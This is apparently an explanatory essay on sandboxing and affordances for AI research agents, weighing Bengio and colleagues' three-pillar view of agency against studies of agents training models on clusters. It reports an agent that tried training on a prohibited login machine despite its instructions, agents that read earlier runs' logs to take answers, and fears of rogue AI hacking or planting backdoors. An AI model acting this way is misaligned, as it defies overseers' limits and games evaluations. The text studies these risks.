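# Sandboxed code execution in automated machine-learning research, and why affordances matter less there

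## Affordances, intelligence and goal-directedness in a research system

Automated machine-learning research is the use of AI systems to do research on AI systems. In its fullest form, an AI system picks a question about a model, writes and runs a program to test it, reads the results and decides what to try next. A system that does this over many steps is called a research agent. Machine learning suits research agents unusually well because its experiments happen in silico, meaning entirely by computation.

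Developers commonly confine the code that a research agent writes to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the code can reach. How much safety this adds depends partly on a distinction from the theory of agency, between what a system is able to do and how well it thinks. The two are easy to separate in most fields, but that is less clear in machine-learning research, where designing an experiment and running it both consist of producing code.

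### Three dimensions of agency

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, February 2025) argues against building very powerful AI agents and proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI" instead. It defines an agent as something that observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals. Decision theory has an older and stricter definition, in which a rational agent has beliefs, expressed as probabilities, and preferences, expressed as numerical utilities, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The paper keeps the emphasis on choice but doesn't require exact maximisation, since any real actor only approximates it. It treats agency as a matter of degree along three dimensions, which it calls pillars.

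Affordances are the actions open to a system, and so the outcomes it could bring about in the world. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, which paralyses nearly all the voluntary muscles but leaves the mind awake. They argue that such a person may be very intelligent but has zero affordances and cannot act causally on the world. This idealises the condition somewhat, since most people who have it keep some control of their eyes and can spell out messages by blinking. Bengio and colleagues say that an AI system in a sandbox has some affordances simply because it can interact with its human operators, who can act. By that standard, blinking out messages would also count as an affordance. Internet access widens a system's range of actions a great deal, and robotics would widen it further. The paper warns against thinking of an internet-only system as severely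 limited, given what human hackers manage from a keyboard and that the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it in reasoning and prediction. Bengio and colleagues also include learning and the efficient use of memory. Reasoning can be explicit, as when a model works through a problem in written steps, or implicit, as when a trained network produces a good prediction immediately. They class planning as a kind of reasoning that predicts which sequence of actions would succeed best. On this definition, a system could plan very well without being able to carry out any part of its plan.

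Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others and acting to bring them about. The paper defines a goal-directed agent more exactly as one that breaks a prior symmetry between outcomes by preferring one to another, all else being equal. A chess program that prefers winning to losing is goal-directed, but a classifier that learns only to assign accurate probabilities to what it observes is not. The classifier does acquire a preference if its designer artificially gives one class twice the weight of another.

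Language models do not fit neatly on either side of this distinction. A model that has only learned the statistics of human text has no goal in the paper's sense, but developers usually give it one by training it further to follow instructions and produce answers that people rate highly. Even without that training, the model can serve a goal if the surrounding code writes the goal into its input at every step and acts on the text it produces. This matters for research agents because the goal can be in the code around the model rather than in the model itself.

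Bengio and colleagues partly credit the scheme to David Krueger, then at Cambridge, and the physicist Max Tegmark. For Krueger, they cite a talk under the title "Safe and trustworthy agents: an oxymoron?". Krueger (2024) gave it as *Invited Talk 4* at *Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents*, a workshop that Pan, Lee and colleagues organised at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. For Tegmark, they cite an article by Alexander Hurst in *The Guardian* and a specific minute of a conference video from 7 February 2025.

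*Scientist AI*, a set of notes on talks that Bengio gave in 2025, reports Krueger's version second-hand. According to the notes, Krueger proposed that any two of intelligence, affordances and "self" (internal goals and intention) are safe together, but that all three are dangerous. "Self" corresponds to what the paper calls goal-directedness, which is the better term here because it doesn't suggest an inner life.

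### The claim that removing one is enough

Bengio and colleagues hold that an AI system needs all three properties to pose the dangers they describe, and conclude that eliminating any one would be "sufficient to mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk". Loss of control, the chief danger, means that people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down, perhaps permanently.

It is plausible that a system needs affordances, intelligence and goal-directedness together to pose a serious risk of disempowering people. A highly intelligent system with firm goals but no affordances can make plans but can't carry them out. If the same system had every affordance but no preference among outcomes, it would have no reason of its own to choose actions that disempower people, though it could still do harm by accident or because a user supplied the missing goal. A system with goals and affordances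 but little intelligence is something like a robotic vacuum cleaner, which *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) gives as an example of low-level agency. The vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room, checks the dust and switches itself on and off, but there is little reason to worry that it will make broader plans.

However, the paper makes the claim in both a weaker and a much stronger form. The sentence above refers to "most categories" of risk. Later, the paper says it has argued that removing a single pillar eliminates agency altogether, which is closer to Krueger's reported view that any two are safe. The weaker version is easier to defend. If each dimension comes in degrees, "removing" one will in practice usually mean reducing it, and what remains may be enough to do damage. Bengio and colleagues evidently recognize this, since their own design restricts both affordances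 and goal-directedness because safety requires redundancy and agency is not all-or-nothing.

According to the notes on Bengio's talks, even a small amount of affordance can make an agentic "oracle" (a system that only answers questions) dangerous. If that is right, anyone who relies on limited affordances alone has to reduce them almost to zero, and a system with no affordances is not much use.

Bengio seems to put more hope in limiting goal-directedness than in limiting affordances. In his April 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025), he reduced the conditions for deliberate harm to two, intention and capability. He thought it very unlikely that anyone would halt the growth of capability, so he saw intention as the place where technical work could make a difference. "Capability" here appears to cover both what a system knows and what it can reach, which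 removes the distinction between intelligence and affordances. He also said that AI systems could be very dangerous before they had any bodily control. He was particularly concerned about using advanced AI agents to speed up AI research, because an agent with deceptive or self-preserving tendencies might plant backdoors in the next generation of systems. He argued that research on future AI should be done by AI systems that are non-agentic and completely trustworthy.

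The claim also assumes that one dimension can be reduced without changing the others. Some ways of dividing up agency make this look harder. *Agency from a causal perspective*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI-safety research, lists eight dimensions, including degrees of freedom and influence, which would both fall under affordances in the three-part scheme. The post also notes that a more intelligent system does not necessarily pursue a goal more coherently, which gives some support to keeping intelligence and goal-directedness apart.

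Chai and Railton, a computer scientist and a philosopher at the University of Michigan, pull in the opposite direction. They describe agency through seven capacities:

- representing the environment, oneself and the behaviours available
- having goals
- assigning expected values to behaviours
- deciding among them
- planning and self-monitoring
- learning from the gap between expectation and outcome
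- exercising all of these without outside control

They argue that the seven work as a connected whole. An agent acts on an expectation and corrects its picture of the world when that expectation proves wrong. Every action is therefore also an experiment, and intelligence in nature had to evolve together with the agency that sustained it. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers reported that it played better as they removed human input.

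If Chai and Railton are right, limiting what a system can do also limits what it can learn. That would help safety, because a single restriction would reduce both affordances and intelligence, but it would seriously hamper research. Their example also suggests, however, that such learning may need little contact with the physical world, since AlphaZero learned by making moves on a simulated board.

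The three-part scheme is still more useful for a research agent, mainly because it covers affordances directly. Chai and Railton's list includes the available behaviours only as something for the agent to represent, but whether a sandbox protects anybody depends on which behaviours are actually available.

### Training runs, harnesses and sandboxes

In machine learning, these abstract dimensions correspond to particular pieces of code and hardware. A model consists of a large set of numbers, its weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. A training run is one execution of the program that sets the weights. This program feeds in examples, measures the error in the outputs, adjusts the weights to reduce it, and repeats this many thousands of times. It periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, to disk. Researchers can test a checkpoint, resume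 an interrupted run from it, or start a different run from it.

On its own, a language model only produces text. The harness is the code around it that gives it tools, memory and a loop of actions. A typical harness passes the model a task, runs any command in the model's reply, adds the result to the next input and repeats. Most of a research agent's affordances come from the harness. Without it, the model would be just as intelligent but could only send text to a reader. The harness often supplies the goal too, as the written task.

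A sandbox works on the other side of the loop, where the commands take effect. It limits which files, networks and credentials (passwords and access keys) a program can reach. A strict sandbox might let a program read one folder, write to another and use a graphics processor, but block everything else. A looser one might also let it download software from the internet. Both are called sandboxes, so readers learn little from the word "sandboxed" without a list of what the sandbox allows.

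The last term, GPU-hour, means one graphics processor (GPU) used for one hour. GPUs are chips that do many calculations at once, which suits training because most of its calculations can run side by side. A training run on eight GPUs for three hours uses 24 GPU-hours, as does a run on one GPU for a whole day. With a budget of 240 GPU-hours, a research agent could do either run ten times or use the whole budget on one larger run. The budget measures how much experimenting a system may do, but not what the experiments are for.

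### Hands in a laboratory

Limiting affordances has its most obvious appeal in a physical laboratory. Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a better catalyst. The system can propose a compound and write out a detailed synthesis, but a person has to order the reagents, weigh them, run the reaction and read the instrument. The system can do the physical work itself only if the laboratory connects it to a robot.

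Safety is easier to manage in a laboratory where the system starts with almost no affordances. Protection does not depend on anyone remembering to remove them, and a visitor could count the instruments the system controls. Physical experiments are also slow, so people have time to intervene. For example, a cell culture may need days to grow, and a biologist who has second thoughts can throw it out during that time. A laboratory can therefore take advice from a system it does not fully trust, and can keep doing so as the system becomes more intelligent, because the system still only gives advice.

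The separation between designing a physical experiment and performing it is imperfect. A technician who follows a system's instructions without understanding them is, in practice, acting as the system's hands. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about a rogue AI in a world without good robots, which might still influence leaders and public opinion, pay people to complete tasks or hack into infrastructure. The separation is also weaker in a laboratory whose equipment can be controlled over a network. Even so, describing a physical experiment is different from performing it, and someone who controls the reagents or the equipment can usually refuse to let it go ahead.

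Unlike a laboratory experiment, a machine-learning experiment is fully described by code, and a computer performs it by running that code. A research agent therefore needs access to such a computer to run its own experiments. This raises the question of how much of the laboratory's safeguard remains in this setting.

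## How an AI system runs a machine-learning experiment

A research agent starts an experiment on a shared computing cluster the way a researcher does, by entering a command. The model inside the agent only produces text. Several ordinary programs act on that text to train a network, and each performs an action when it receives a particular kind of text. Most restrictions on a research agent work by changing one of these programs, so this section describes them in order.

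*AgentJet* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits The AI Scientist, a 2024 system from the company Sakana AI, with automating the whole research cycle, from an idea through code and experiments to a written paper and its peer review. *AgentJet* also says that such systems have mostly worked on tasks that finish within minutes. The agents described below worked for hours, days or weeks, and some spent much of that time waiting for processors.

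### From a line of text to a trained network

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, August 2026) documents one research agent in unusual detail. A single language model was the only researcher on a design problem in image recognition. A standard vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses attention, an operation that lets each patch draw on information from the others. Safdar and Saadeldin ruled out attention between patches and allowed it only between channels, which are the different features that a network computes across the whole image. They chose this problem partly because most published recipes don't apply to it, so the agent could not simply copy one.

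The agent worked at an ordinary command line. Its first experiment is a good example, although some of the steps below reached their final form only after early problems.

The model first issues a command to open the research log, a file that describes every earlier experiment. The harness runs the command and adds the file's contents to the model's next input. The model then writes a hypothesis about changing a single variable and gives a reason for testing it. In later phases, it can also search the literature first, and it must either cite a source or declare that the idea is its own extrapolation. These steps change nothing outside the agent's own files and conversation.

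The model then makes its edit. In the first experiment, it changed the CA_MLP_RATIO setting in a configuration file to 4.0, 4.0 and 1.0, one value for each stage of the network. This added a feedforward layer, a further round of calculation after each attention step. The harness saves the edited file to disk, which does not start any training. A small utility recalculates the network's size and the expected running time, and the agent logs the motivation, the change and the budget before continuing.

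The AI system starts the experiment by writing a command that submits a script to Slurm, a scheduler that many research clusters use to share out their processors. The script states what program to run and what hardware it needs. Slurm puts the job in a queue, reserves the processors when they become free and starts the program. In the chemist's laboratory, a person would have to decide to carry out the synthesis at this point. Slurm checks only whether the account may use the processors and whether enough of them are available, not what the program is for.

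The agent then ends its turn, and the model produces nothing while the job waits and runs. After each epoch (one pass through the training images), the training program sends its error and accuracy figures to a tracking service. When training ends, the program writes a marker to its log file. A short script watches for this marker and sends the agent a new prompt in the same terminal. Without the script, the agent would have to keep querying Slurm to see whether the job had finished, using tokens each time.

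Once it has control again, the agent extracts the final accuracy from the training log, records it with a short interpretation, and compares it with the best result so far. If the new result is better, the model outputs a commit command, and Git, a version-control program, saves the changed code as the new starting point. Otherwise, the agent restores the old code. Either way, it returns to the log and starts again.

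The first experiment changed three numbers in a text file and raised accuracy from 69.67% to 91.08% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Each later change that the agent kept added less than one percentage point. In a typical cycle, the edit took the agent less than a minute and the submission took seconds, but training took minutes to days. Safdar and Saadeldin estimate that queueing and training made up about 90% of the elapsed time.

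### A shared cluster or a set of services

A research agent can get access to processors in more than one way. Two studies from October 2026 took nearly opposite approaches.

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents, each built on a different frontier model. Each agent had six days to turn the same NVIDIA language model, with about 30 billion parameters, into a useful assistant. This work is called post-training because it begins after a model has learned to predict text. The starting model had not learned to end its answers, so every agent had to teach it that first.

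Each agent had its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with internet access and an account on a Slurm cluster of 64 GPUs. An agent could hold up to 16 GPUs at once, but the scheduler could take back eight of them for other jobs. No job could run for more than 24 hours. Each agent had 1,000 GPU-hours in total, plus $300 for its own model calls. Ten agents with 16 GPUs each would need 160, so they had to queue. Huang and colleagues consider this realistic because researchers in a shared laboratory also have to plan around a queue.

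The harness ran on a separate management machine that also held the models' access keys. Through the harness, an agent could run commands on its virtual machine and on the cluster, read and write files, wait for jobs, check its budget, and nominate a checkpoint as its entry. An agent could therefore do almost anything on its own machine without finding a key there that would let it call models outside its budget.

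This design lets the agents write their own training programs, which caused most of the trouble. GLM-5.3, one of the ten agents, spent seven hours and 39 test jobs on memory errors before replacing a standard training library with its own code, which ran about seven times faster. One of Kimi K3's jobs waited in the queue for almost 31 hours. MiniMax M3.1 Flash ran four jobs that each reserved 120 GB of a machine's RAM, which left four GPUs idle and blocked a job that GLM-5.3 had submitted. Agents on a shared cluster can delay each other's experiments this way without breaking any rules.

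Other failures occurred when software acted on what an agent had written. Step 5 Preview found that two of its new models were unchanged copies of an old one, because training had crashed while the records showed the jobs as completed. MiMo-V2.6-Pro was working on the end-of-turn token, the special symbol that marks the end of an answer. When it wrote the symbol in a command, its own message broke off, presumably because the software running MiMo treated the symbol as an instruction to stop. All ten agents still produced a working assistant.

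Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RSIGym*, kept nearly all of this machinery away from the agent. Their research agent sits in a container, a lightweight isolated environment, which has no GPU and holds only its code, data and notes. It has no drivers to install and no scheduler to deal with. Instead, it sends requests over the network to five services:

| Service | What the agent sends | What it gets back |
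|---|---|---|
| Training | A data set, training settings and, if it likes, its own loss function | Measurements from each step and the name of a checkpoint |
| Inference | A prompt for the base model or one of its checkpoints | The model's reply, including any tool calls |
| Rollout | A prompt for a frontier model | A reply to use as training data or as a judgement |
| Evaluation | A job description and, if it likes, its own harness | Scores for each task, with full transcripts and logs |
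| Sandbox | A request for an isolated machine | A place to run other code |

Here, the agent starts a training run by sending a request to a web address. Outside companies do the work behind most of the platform's services. The platform holds the credentials for those companies, and the agent has a single key that is valid for its own run. Before acting on a request, each service checks with a shared authorization service that the key permits the action and that enough money remains. Huang and colleagues kept the credentials for the agent's own model on a separate machine, but here the container holds them.

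A training request returns a reference number immediately, and the run continues in the background, so the agent can start several experiments at once and cancel the ones that look unpromising. Safdar and Saadeldin allowed only one experiment at a time to make it clear which change had caused which result.

Meng and colleagues argue that ready-made services make comparisons fairer, because differences between agents then reflect their research decisions rather than their skill at setting up machines. Whether this is an advantage depends partly on what one wants to measure. Getting a training program to run is a large part of real research, as GLM-5.3's seven hours suggest, and the services leave that ability untested. They also limit which experiments an agent can run. The training service only does LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.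 Four of the ten final models in the first stage of RSI Arena came from training all the weights, which this service could not have done.

RSIGym also comes with a formal statement of the research task. Let M be the target model and h its harness, and let M₀ and h₀ be the versions at the start. The final system is then

(M⋆, h⋆) = π(M₀, h₀, E; P, B)

where E is the evaluation, P is the set of changes that the agent may make, and B is its budget for the services. The remaining symbol, π, stands for the whole research process, in which the agent produces candidates, tests them and selects one. The agent's achievement is the score of the final system under E minus the score of the starting system. If P allows changes only to the harness, for example, then M⋆ is the same as M₀ and any improvement has to come from the code around the model.

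This notation usefully separates permissions (P) and budget (B) from the agent. In practice, P is a group of settings attached to the agent's key, so experimenters can change it without rebuilding anything. An agent without access to the training service can only work on the harness. If it has access but the training settings and harness are fixed, it can only improve the data. Experimenters can also fix P and vary B to see what an agent does with more money.

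The formula is less precise than it looks. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs with identical inputs can produce different systems, and Meng and colleagues ran each configuration only once. π also includes the research agent's own harness (Claude Code or Codex in these experiments) as well as its intelligence, and the harness supplies some affordances of its own.

AgentJet, which Fu and colleagues built for reinforcement learning, divides the work in a third way. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its actions. Servers hold the model's weights and the training state, and a research agent connects to them from outside as a client. The agent can revise a hypothesis or restart a failed worker while the weights stay safe on the server. This matters mainly for runs that last several days, where a crash in the agent's environment could otherwise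 stop training.

### Ten weeks of architecture research

The image-recognition agent ran for about ten weeks, submitting around 150 jobs and using about 2,400 GPU-hours. Runs that lasted at least five minutes had a median length of about two and a half hours, and the longest took six days. Safdar and Saadeldin gave the agent four classes of affordance and deliberately kept each one minimal. Three were version control for its code, a tracking service for its results and, from the second phase, access to scientific literature. They name the fourth as the persistent research log in their abstract and as access to the cluster in their methods section, but the agent clearly needed both.

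Progress slowed sharply after the first six hypotheses. The agent kept four of those, which raised accuracy by an average of 5.71 percentage points each. It kept five of the next seven, but these added only about a third of a point each. Over the following 29 experiments it kept six, for an average of 0.17 points. Most of these experiments adjusted settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The agent still had plenty of ideas but did not recognize that it needed a different kind.

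Safdar and Saadeldin then gave the agent access to the literature and changed its instructions to permit new code. Experiments that altered code rose from 2 of 42 to 16 of 21, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 95.10% to 96.59%. Since the model had not changed, they conclude that the actions available to an agent matter most to how productive its research is over a long period.

That conclusion seems too strong for the evidence. The share of successful hypotheses rose only from 36% to 38% between the two phases, although it had fallen to 21% during the long stall. The agent's gains improved modestly, from about 1 point in the 29 experiments before the change to about 1.5 points in the 21 after it. Safdar and Saadeldin also acknowledge that they changed the tools and the instructions together, so nobody can say how much the literature contributed. The agent's clear permission to write code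 may have mattered more. With only one run, it is also possible that the agent would have found a way forward by itself.

Some of the smaller gains may not be real. The agent kept one change that raised accuracy by 0.01 points and later discarded another with the same gain. If it was using the standard CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, each gain was one more correct answer. Repeating a run with a different random starting point can easily change the result by more than that, and Safdar and Saadeldin had no budget to repeat every accepted experiment.

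The agent did make some sensible discoveries. Standard vision transformers usually do better with several attention "heads", which run attention in parallel on different parts of the data. The agent tested this twice for attention between channels, found that a single head worked better both times, and kept it. Safdar and Saadeldin describe this as overturning a standard design choice, but they also say that an earlier channel-attention network, XCiT, uses a single head for the same reason. They leave open whether such rediscoveries show good judgement or repeat something from the model's training data.

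Results from small problems often failed to carry over to larger ones. On CIFAR-10, the agent gained 0.68 points by switching off Mixup and a related technique, which blend training images together. It kept both off when it moved to CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, and then gained 0.77 points by switching Mixup back on. Two other training decisions reversed in the same way. The agent started to re-examine these settings only after it was instructed to.

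The last phase used ImageNet-1K, a much larger collection of images, and brought little improvement. The agent kept two of 18 changes and raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%, with a network about a fifth larger. It then tried five small variations on its best design, and all failed. In its notes, the agent repeatedly called for a change of direction, in one case to "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but on the next turn it would propose another variation. When it finally tried a different design, the program crashed at the start. The agent found the cause and fixed it in one line, but the design did no better.

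Safdar and Saadeldin attribute much of this caution to the loop. The agent keeps a change only if it improves the current best design, a method called hill-climbing. This can leave it with a design that is better than similar ones but worse than others it never reached. The rules also gave the agent no way to develop two designs side by side or to combine two changes that had each failed alone. The rules do not fully explain the caution, however, because after a bold idea failed, the agent went back to small changes for several turns even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt.

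Some of the agent's failures were in running jobs on the cluster rather than in the science. Early on, it sometimes treated an experiment as finished when it had only submitted the job. It also mistook queued jobs for running ones and interpreted results that did not exist, until Safdar and Saadeldin replaced the scheduler's output with a simple status of queued, running or finished. The failure most relevant to safety involved the cluster's login machine, which all users share and where nobody is supposed to train models. The agent's instructions prohibited training there, but they were only text in the model's input, and the agent tried anyway. Safdar and Saadeldin then installed a script that rejects training commands outside a Slurm job.

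People also did more than the phrase "sole researcher" suggests. Safdar and Saadeldin list nine interventions, including the original brief and the decision to stop, and report one to two hours of oversight on each active day. They say that none of these interventions involved a tactical decision, such as which hypothesis to test. However, their brief for the last phase offered five example directions, and the agent tried a version of each.

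## Does the line between affordance and intelligence collapse when experiments are code?

A more intelligent research agent writes better programs, and a machine-learning experiment can seem to need nothing more than a good program. If so, a system's affordances may not be separate from its intelligence.

### The argument for collapse

The argument that the distinction collapses has five steps:

1. In machine-learning research, a program fully describes an experiment, and running the program performs it.
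2. An interpreter, the software that carries out code, runs any valid program. One permission, to run code, therefore grants an open-ended set of actions.
3. Two systems with this permission in the same environment have the same actions open to them.
4. The two can still achieve very different things, and the difference comes from their skill in choosing and writing programs.
5. So in this field, more intelligence amounts to more affordance.

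An extreme case shows how much depends on skill. Suppose an expert research agent and a program that types random characters use identical shells (command lines that run whatever is typed) on the same machine, with the same permissions. Both could in principle enter the same commands. But there are more than 10¹⁹⁷⁷ possible texts of 1,000 keyboard characters, and hardly any are useful experiments, so the random program would almost certainly never produce one.

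The conclusion has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, the distinction disappears, and anyone who knows how intelligent a research agent is also knows what it can do. On the weak reading, the distinction survives, but once a system can run code, further permissions add little compared with greater skill.

If the strong claim were true, developers could not limit a research agent's affordances without also limiting its intelligence. They would lose one of the two restrictions in the design by Bengio and colleagues, which limits affordances and goal-directedness but leaves the system intelligent. Under the weak claim, developers would still have a powerful control in withholding permission to run code. Once they granted it, they would gain little from adjusting the remaining permissions one by one.

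### Nominal actions and reachable outcomes

The argument uses "affordance" to mean both the actions a system can take and its "capacity to create desired outcomes in the world". The definition from Bengio and colleagues connects the two with only a "thus", which leaves out skill. A beginner and a concert pianist have the same 88 keys, but only the pianist can play a Chopin étude.

Two terms, coined here along with their symbols, help keep the senses apart. Let E be a system's environment, including its permissions, files, network connections, processors and budget.

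- The nominal actions, A(E), are the commands that the environment lets a system issue.
- The reachable outcomes, R(s, E), are the results that a particular system s could bring about in E fairly reliably if it tried.

It is also useful to have a symbol, O(E), for every result that some sequence of permitted commands would produce, whether or not any existing system could find that sequence. Then

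R(s, E) ⊆ O(E)

A system can reach only what its environment makes possible, O(E), however skilled it is. Its skill determines how much of O(E) it can reach.

In these terms, the third step of the argument is that A(E) is the same for both systems, and the fourth is that R(s, E) differs between them. The conclusion follows only if "affordance" means nominal actions at the start and reachable outcomes at the end. The strong claim is true only if R depends on s alone, and the five steps don't show that it does.

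The openness of an interpreter also matters less than it seems to, because the sandbox still limits what a program can do. A Python program that downloads a file is valid with or without a network connection, but without one it fails with an error when the interpreter runs it. Two sandboxes can therefore have almost the same nominal actions and very different possible outcomes, so a developer learns very little about a sandbox's safety from knowing only that it accepts any program.

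Developers rarely know everything in O(E). If a sandbox has a flaw that lets a program escape, the escape belongs to O(E) from the start, even if no system finds it for years. When a more skilled system finds it, the system appears to have created a new affordance, though the environment has not changed.

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI-safety organisation, draw similar distinctions in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, which they wrote to help auditors work out which properties of an AI system to examine. A system's "absolute capabilities" are everything it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. Its "contextual capabilities" are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. Its "reachable capabilities" also include what it could do with affordances it could obtain from its present position. A trained model in cold storage,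 for example, keeps all its absolute capabilities but can do nothing until somebody loads it.

Sharkey and colleagues describe absolute capabilities and available affordances as orthogonal, meaning either can change while the other stays the same. This is a direct argument against the strong claim. If a developer disconnects a model from the internet, the model can no longer browse the web, but it is just as intelligent.

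In another example, they suggest that GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers by itself but could do so by finding a calculator on the web. With an interpreter, it could write a one-line program instead. A system that can code can make many of its own tools, so although skill and affordances may start out independent, the more skilled system will probably end up with more affordances over a long run.

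Philosophers make a related distinction between generic and specific abilities. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) illustrates it with the difference between a baseball player being able to hit a home run in general and being able to hit one on the next pitch. People usually discuss AI capabilities in the generic sense, as when they say that GPT-4 can pass a bar exam. A developer setting up a sandbox needs to know about a specific ability, such as whether this agent can train this model on this machine tonight, which depends on the machine as well as the agent.

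### Different models in the same sandbox

Some experimental evidence supports the claim that skill separates systems with equal permissions. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) gave several models the same harness and simulated instruments. In one task, the agent had to design a material by choosing 40 numbers between 0 and 1. Each experiment returned noisy measurements of properties such as hardness, and every experiment after the first 15 lowered the agent's score. In some configurations, the agent could also write and run Python in a sandbox.

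With the sandbox, Gemini 3.1 ran about 159 experiments on average and GPT-5.4 about 35. The Gemini models often built elaborate statistical models of the material and searched very large numbers of candidates. GPT-5.4 tended to write small scripts that tested variations on its best result so far. Gemini 3.1 found better materials on average, but it used many more experiments and its programs hit the sandbox's limits much more often. Rowstron and Chadha conclude that a Python sandbox "exposes the model's search policy".

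This is good evidence that the same nominal actions can lead to very different outcomes, but weaker evidence that intelligence explains the difference. Rowstron and Chadha argue that it matters less which model is smarter than which one searches in a way that suits the environment, and neither model was better in every respect. "Skill" in the fourth step seems to include habits and judgement about cost as well as reasoning ability.

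The environment still mattered, too. Many of the failed programs were based on reasonable ideas but needed more time or memory than the sandbox allowed. Some would presumably have finished on a larger machine, so the limits reduced what the more ambitious models could achieve.

Another problem in early runs was that agents could see the logs of previous attempts, and some tried to read the answers there instead of discovering them through new experiments. Nobody had planned for this, and an agent had to be reasonably capable to think of it. Rowstron and Chadha then isolated the runs from one another and restricted what the agents could remember, which closed off that source of answers for every model, regardless of its capability.

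### A causal question in a computer and in a dish

The collapse argument sounds more plausible in machine learning than in biology because experiments on a network depend so little on the physical world. Researchers in both fields ask whether a particular component causes a particular behaviour. They might ask whether one neuron makes a small language model close its quotation marks, or whether one gene makes the cells in a dish divide faster. The natural experiment in both cases is to switch off the component and see what changes.

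| Step | Small language model | Cell culture |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain a subject | Copy a file of weights | Thaw cells from a freezer and grow them in an incubator for several days |
| Set up a control | Copy the file again, which gives an identical model | Divide the cells between dishes, which gives similar but not identical groups |
| Switch off the component | Write a line of code that sets the neuron's output to zero | Add a reagent that silences the gene, then test whether it worked |
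| Wait | Seconds of processor time | Days for the protein to disappear and the cells to divide |
| Measure | Save the model's output and the activity of every neuron | Stain and count the cells, using a microscope or another instrument |
| Repeat for another component | Change one number and run the program again | Buy another reagent and prepare new dishes |

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of artificial neural networks, lists several of these advantages in a comparison with research on brains. A researcher can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as necessary, without noise or fatigue, and can return to the same neurons later, whereas an electrode cannot stay in a brain indefinitely. Researchers at different institutions can study the same network, while no two brains have the same neurons. Experiments on networks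 also don't need approval from an ethics board.

Every step of the language-model experiment needs only a processor, electricity, storage and permission to use them. The cell-culture experiment needs different supplies, instruments and manual work at almost every step, and a person could refuse to provide any of these. An AI system that can run code already has what it needs to do the whole language-model experiment, but one person can stop that experiment by taking away the processor.

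The difference shrinks when the experiment involves training. To find out whether a certain kind of training data causes a behaviour, a researcher must train the model again without that data. This can still be quick if the model is small. For example, *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), a study of an agent that trained a simulated four-legged robot, describes a public project called AutoResearch in which an agent repeatedly edits the training code for a language model on one GPU, runs a short experiment and evaluates the result. At larger scales, the wait becomes more like a biologist's. Safdar and Saadeldin's longest training run took six days, which is long enough to grow a culture of cells.

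Code can run experiments in physical laboratories as well as in machine learning. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley that made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days of continuous operation. The survey treats such a laboratory as the machine that runs the agent's code.

However, A-Lab's commands work only because people built and connected its equipment. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) stresses that laboratory automation depends on far more than a language model, including reliable schedulers, calibrated instruments and samples that machines can identify. An agent in a robotic laboratory can combine the available equipment in new ways, but it can't use a new type of instrument until somebody installs it. In machine learning, a new instrument is often just a program that the agent can write itself. The second step of the collapse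 argument is therefore much closer to the truth for a computing cluster than for a robotic laboratory.

Working only on a computer also limits research less in machine learning than in other sciences. *Embodied Science* (2026) argues that automated research systems only appear to close the research loop, because their scope "remains confined to computational domains". This is a serious limitation in chemistry, where a simulated reaction may fail in a flask, but it matters much less when the subject is itself a computer program. *ScienceFlow* (2026) calls machine-learning engineering a "fully simulated discovery loop", but "simulated" is slightly too weak, because an agent that trains a network in a sandbox produces a real network and a real experimental result.

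*Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes a contrasting case from physics, in which an AI system found more than a dozen new designs for gravitational-wave detectors, instruments that measure tiny ripples in space. Software can check the calculations, and the designs are at least theoretically more sensitive than existing ones. Krenn and his collaborators spent half a year analysing them without understanding the main idea. The system is evidently very good at design, but that does not give it the means to build a detector.

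### Can intelligence provide its own affordances?

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, comes close to stating the strong claim. The post supports describing AI systems by their affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, but adds that "enough intelligence can lead to the other two trivially".

The post gives no reasons for this remark, but Bengio and colleagues fear that a rogue AI could use persuasion and hacking, both of which would give it new ways to act. They also say a more intelligent agent can choose finer and better targeted actions.

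A system that finds a password in a folder it has permission to read can use whatever the password unlocks. A less capable system might have missed the password, but no system could have found it if it weren't there. Huang and colleagues kept the keys for their agents' models on a separate machine, so even a very clever agent that searched its own machine would not have found them. Intelligence helps a system make the most of its environment, which may include the people who read its output, but "trivially" is too strong, because a model in cold storage stays there however intelligent it is.

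The post also argues, in the other direction, that a system cannot work out what causes what without either making causal assumptions or taking actions. If a neuron is active whenever a model closes its quotation marks, the neuron may cause the closing mark, or both may be responses to the same earlier text. Switching off the neuron helps to distinguish these two explanations, which observation alone may never do.

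A commenter replied that useful causal assumptions are easy to find, since causes generally come before their effects and people are usually right when they describe causes. The post's author answered that a system relying on such assumptions would be indexing human knowledge rather than doing science. The commenter is probably right that a system can learn a lot about causes by reading, but the author has the better case for research, which is largely about questions nobody has answered yet. If so, a system needs some affordances to become more knowledgeable, and affordances and intelligence depend on each other without being the same thing.

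### What skill cannot supply

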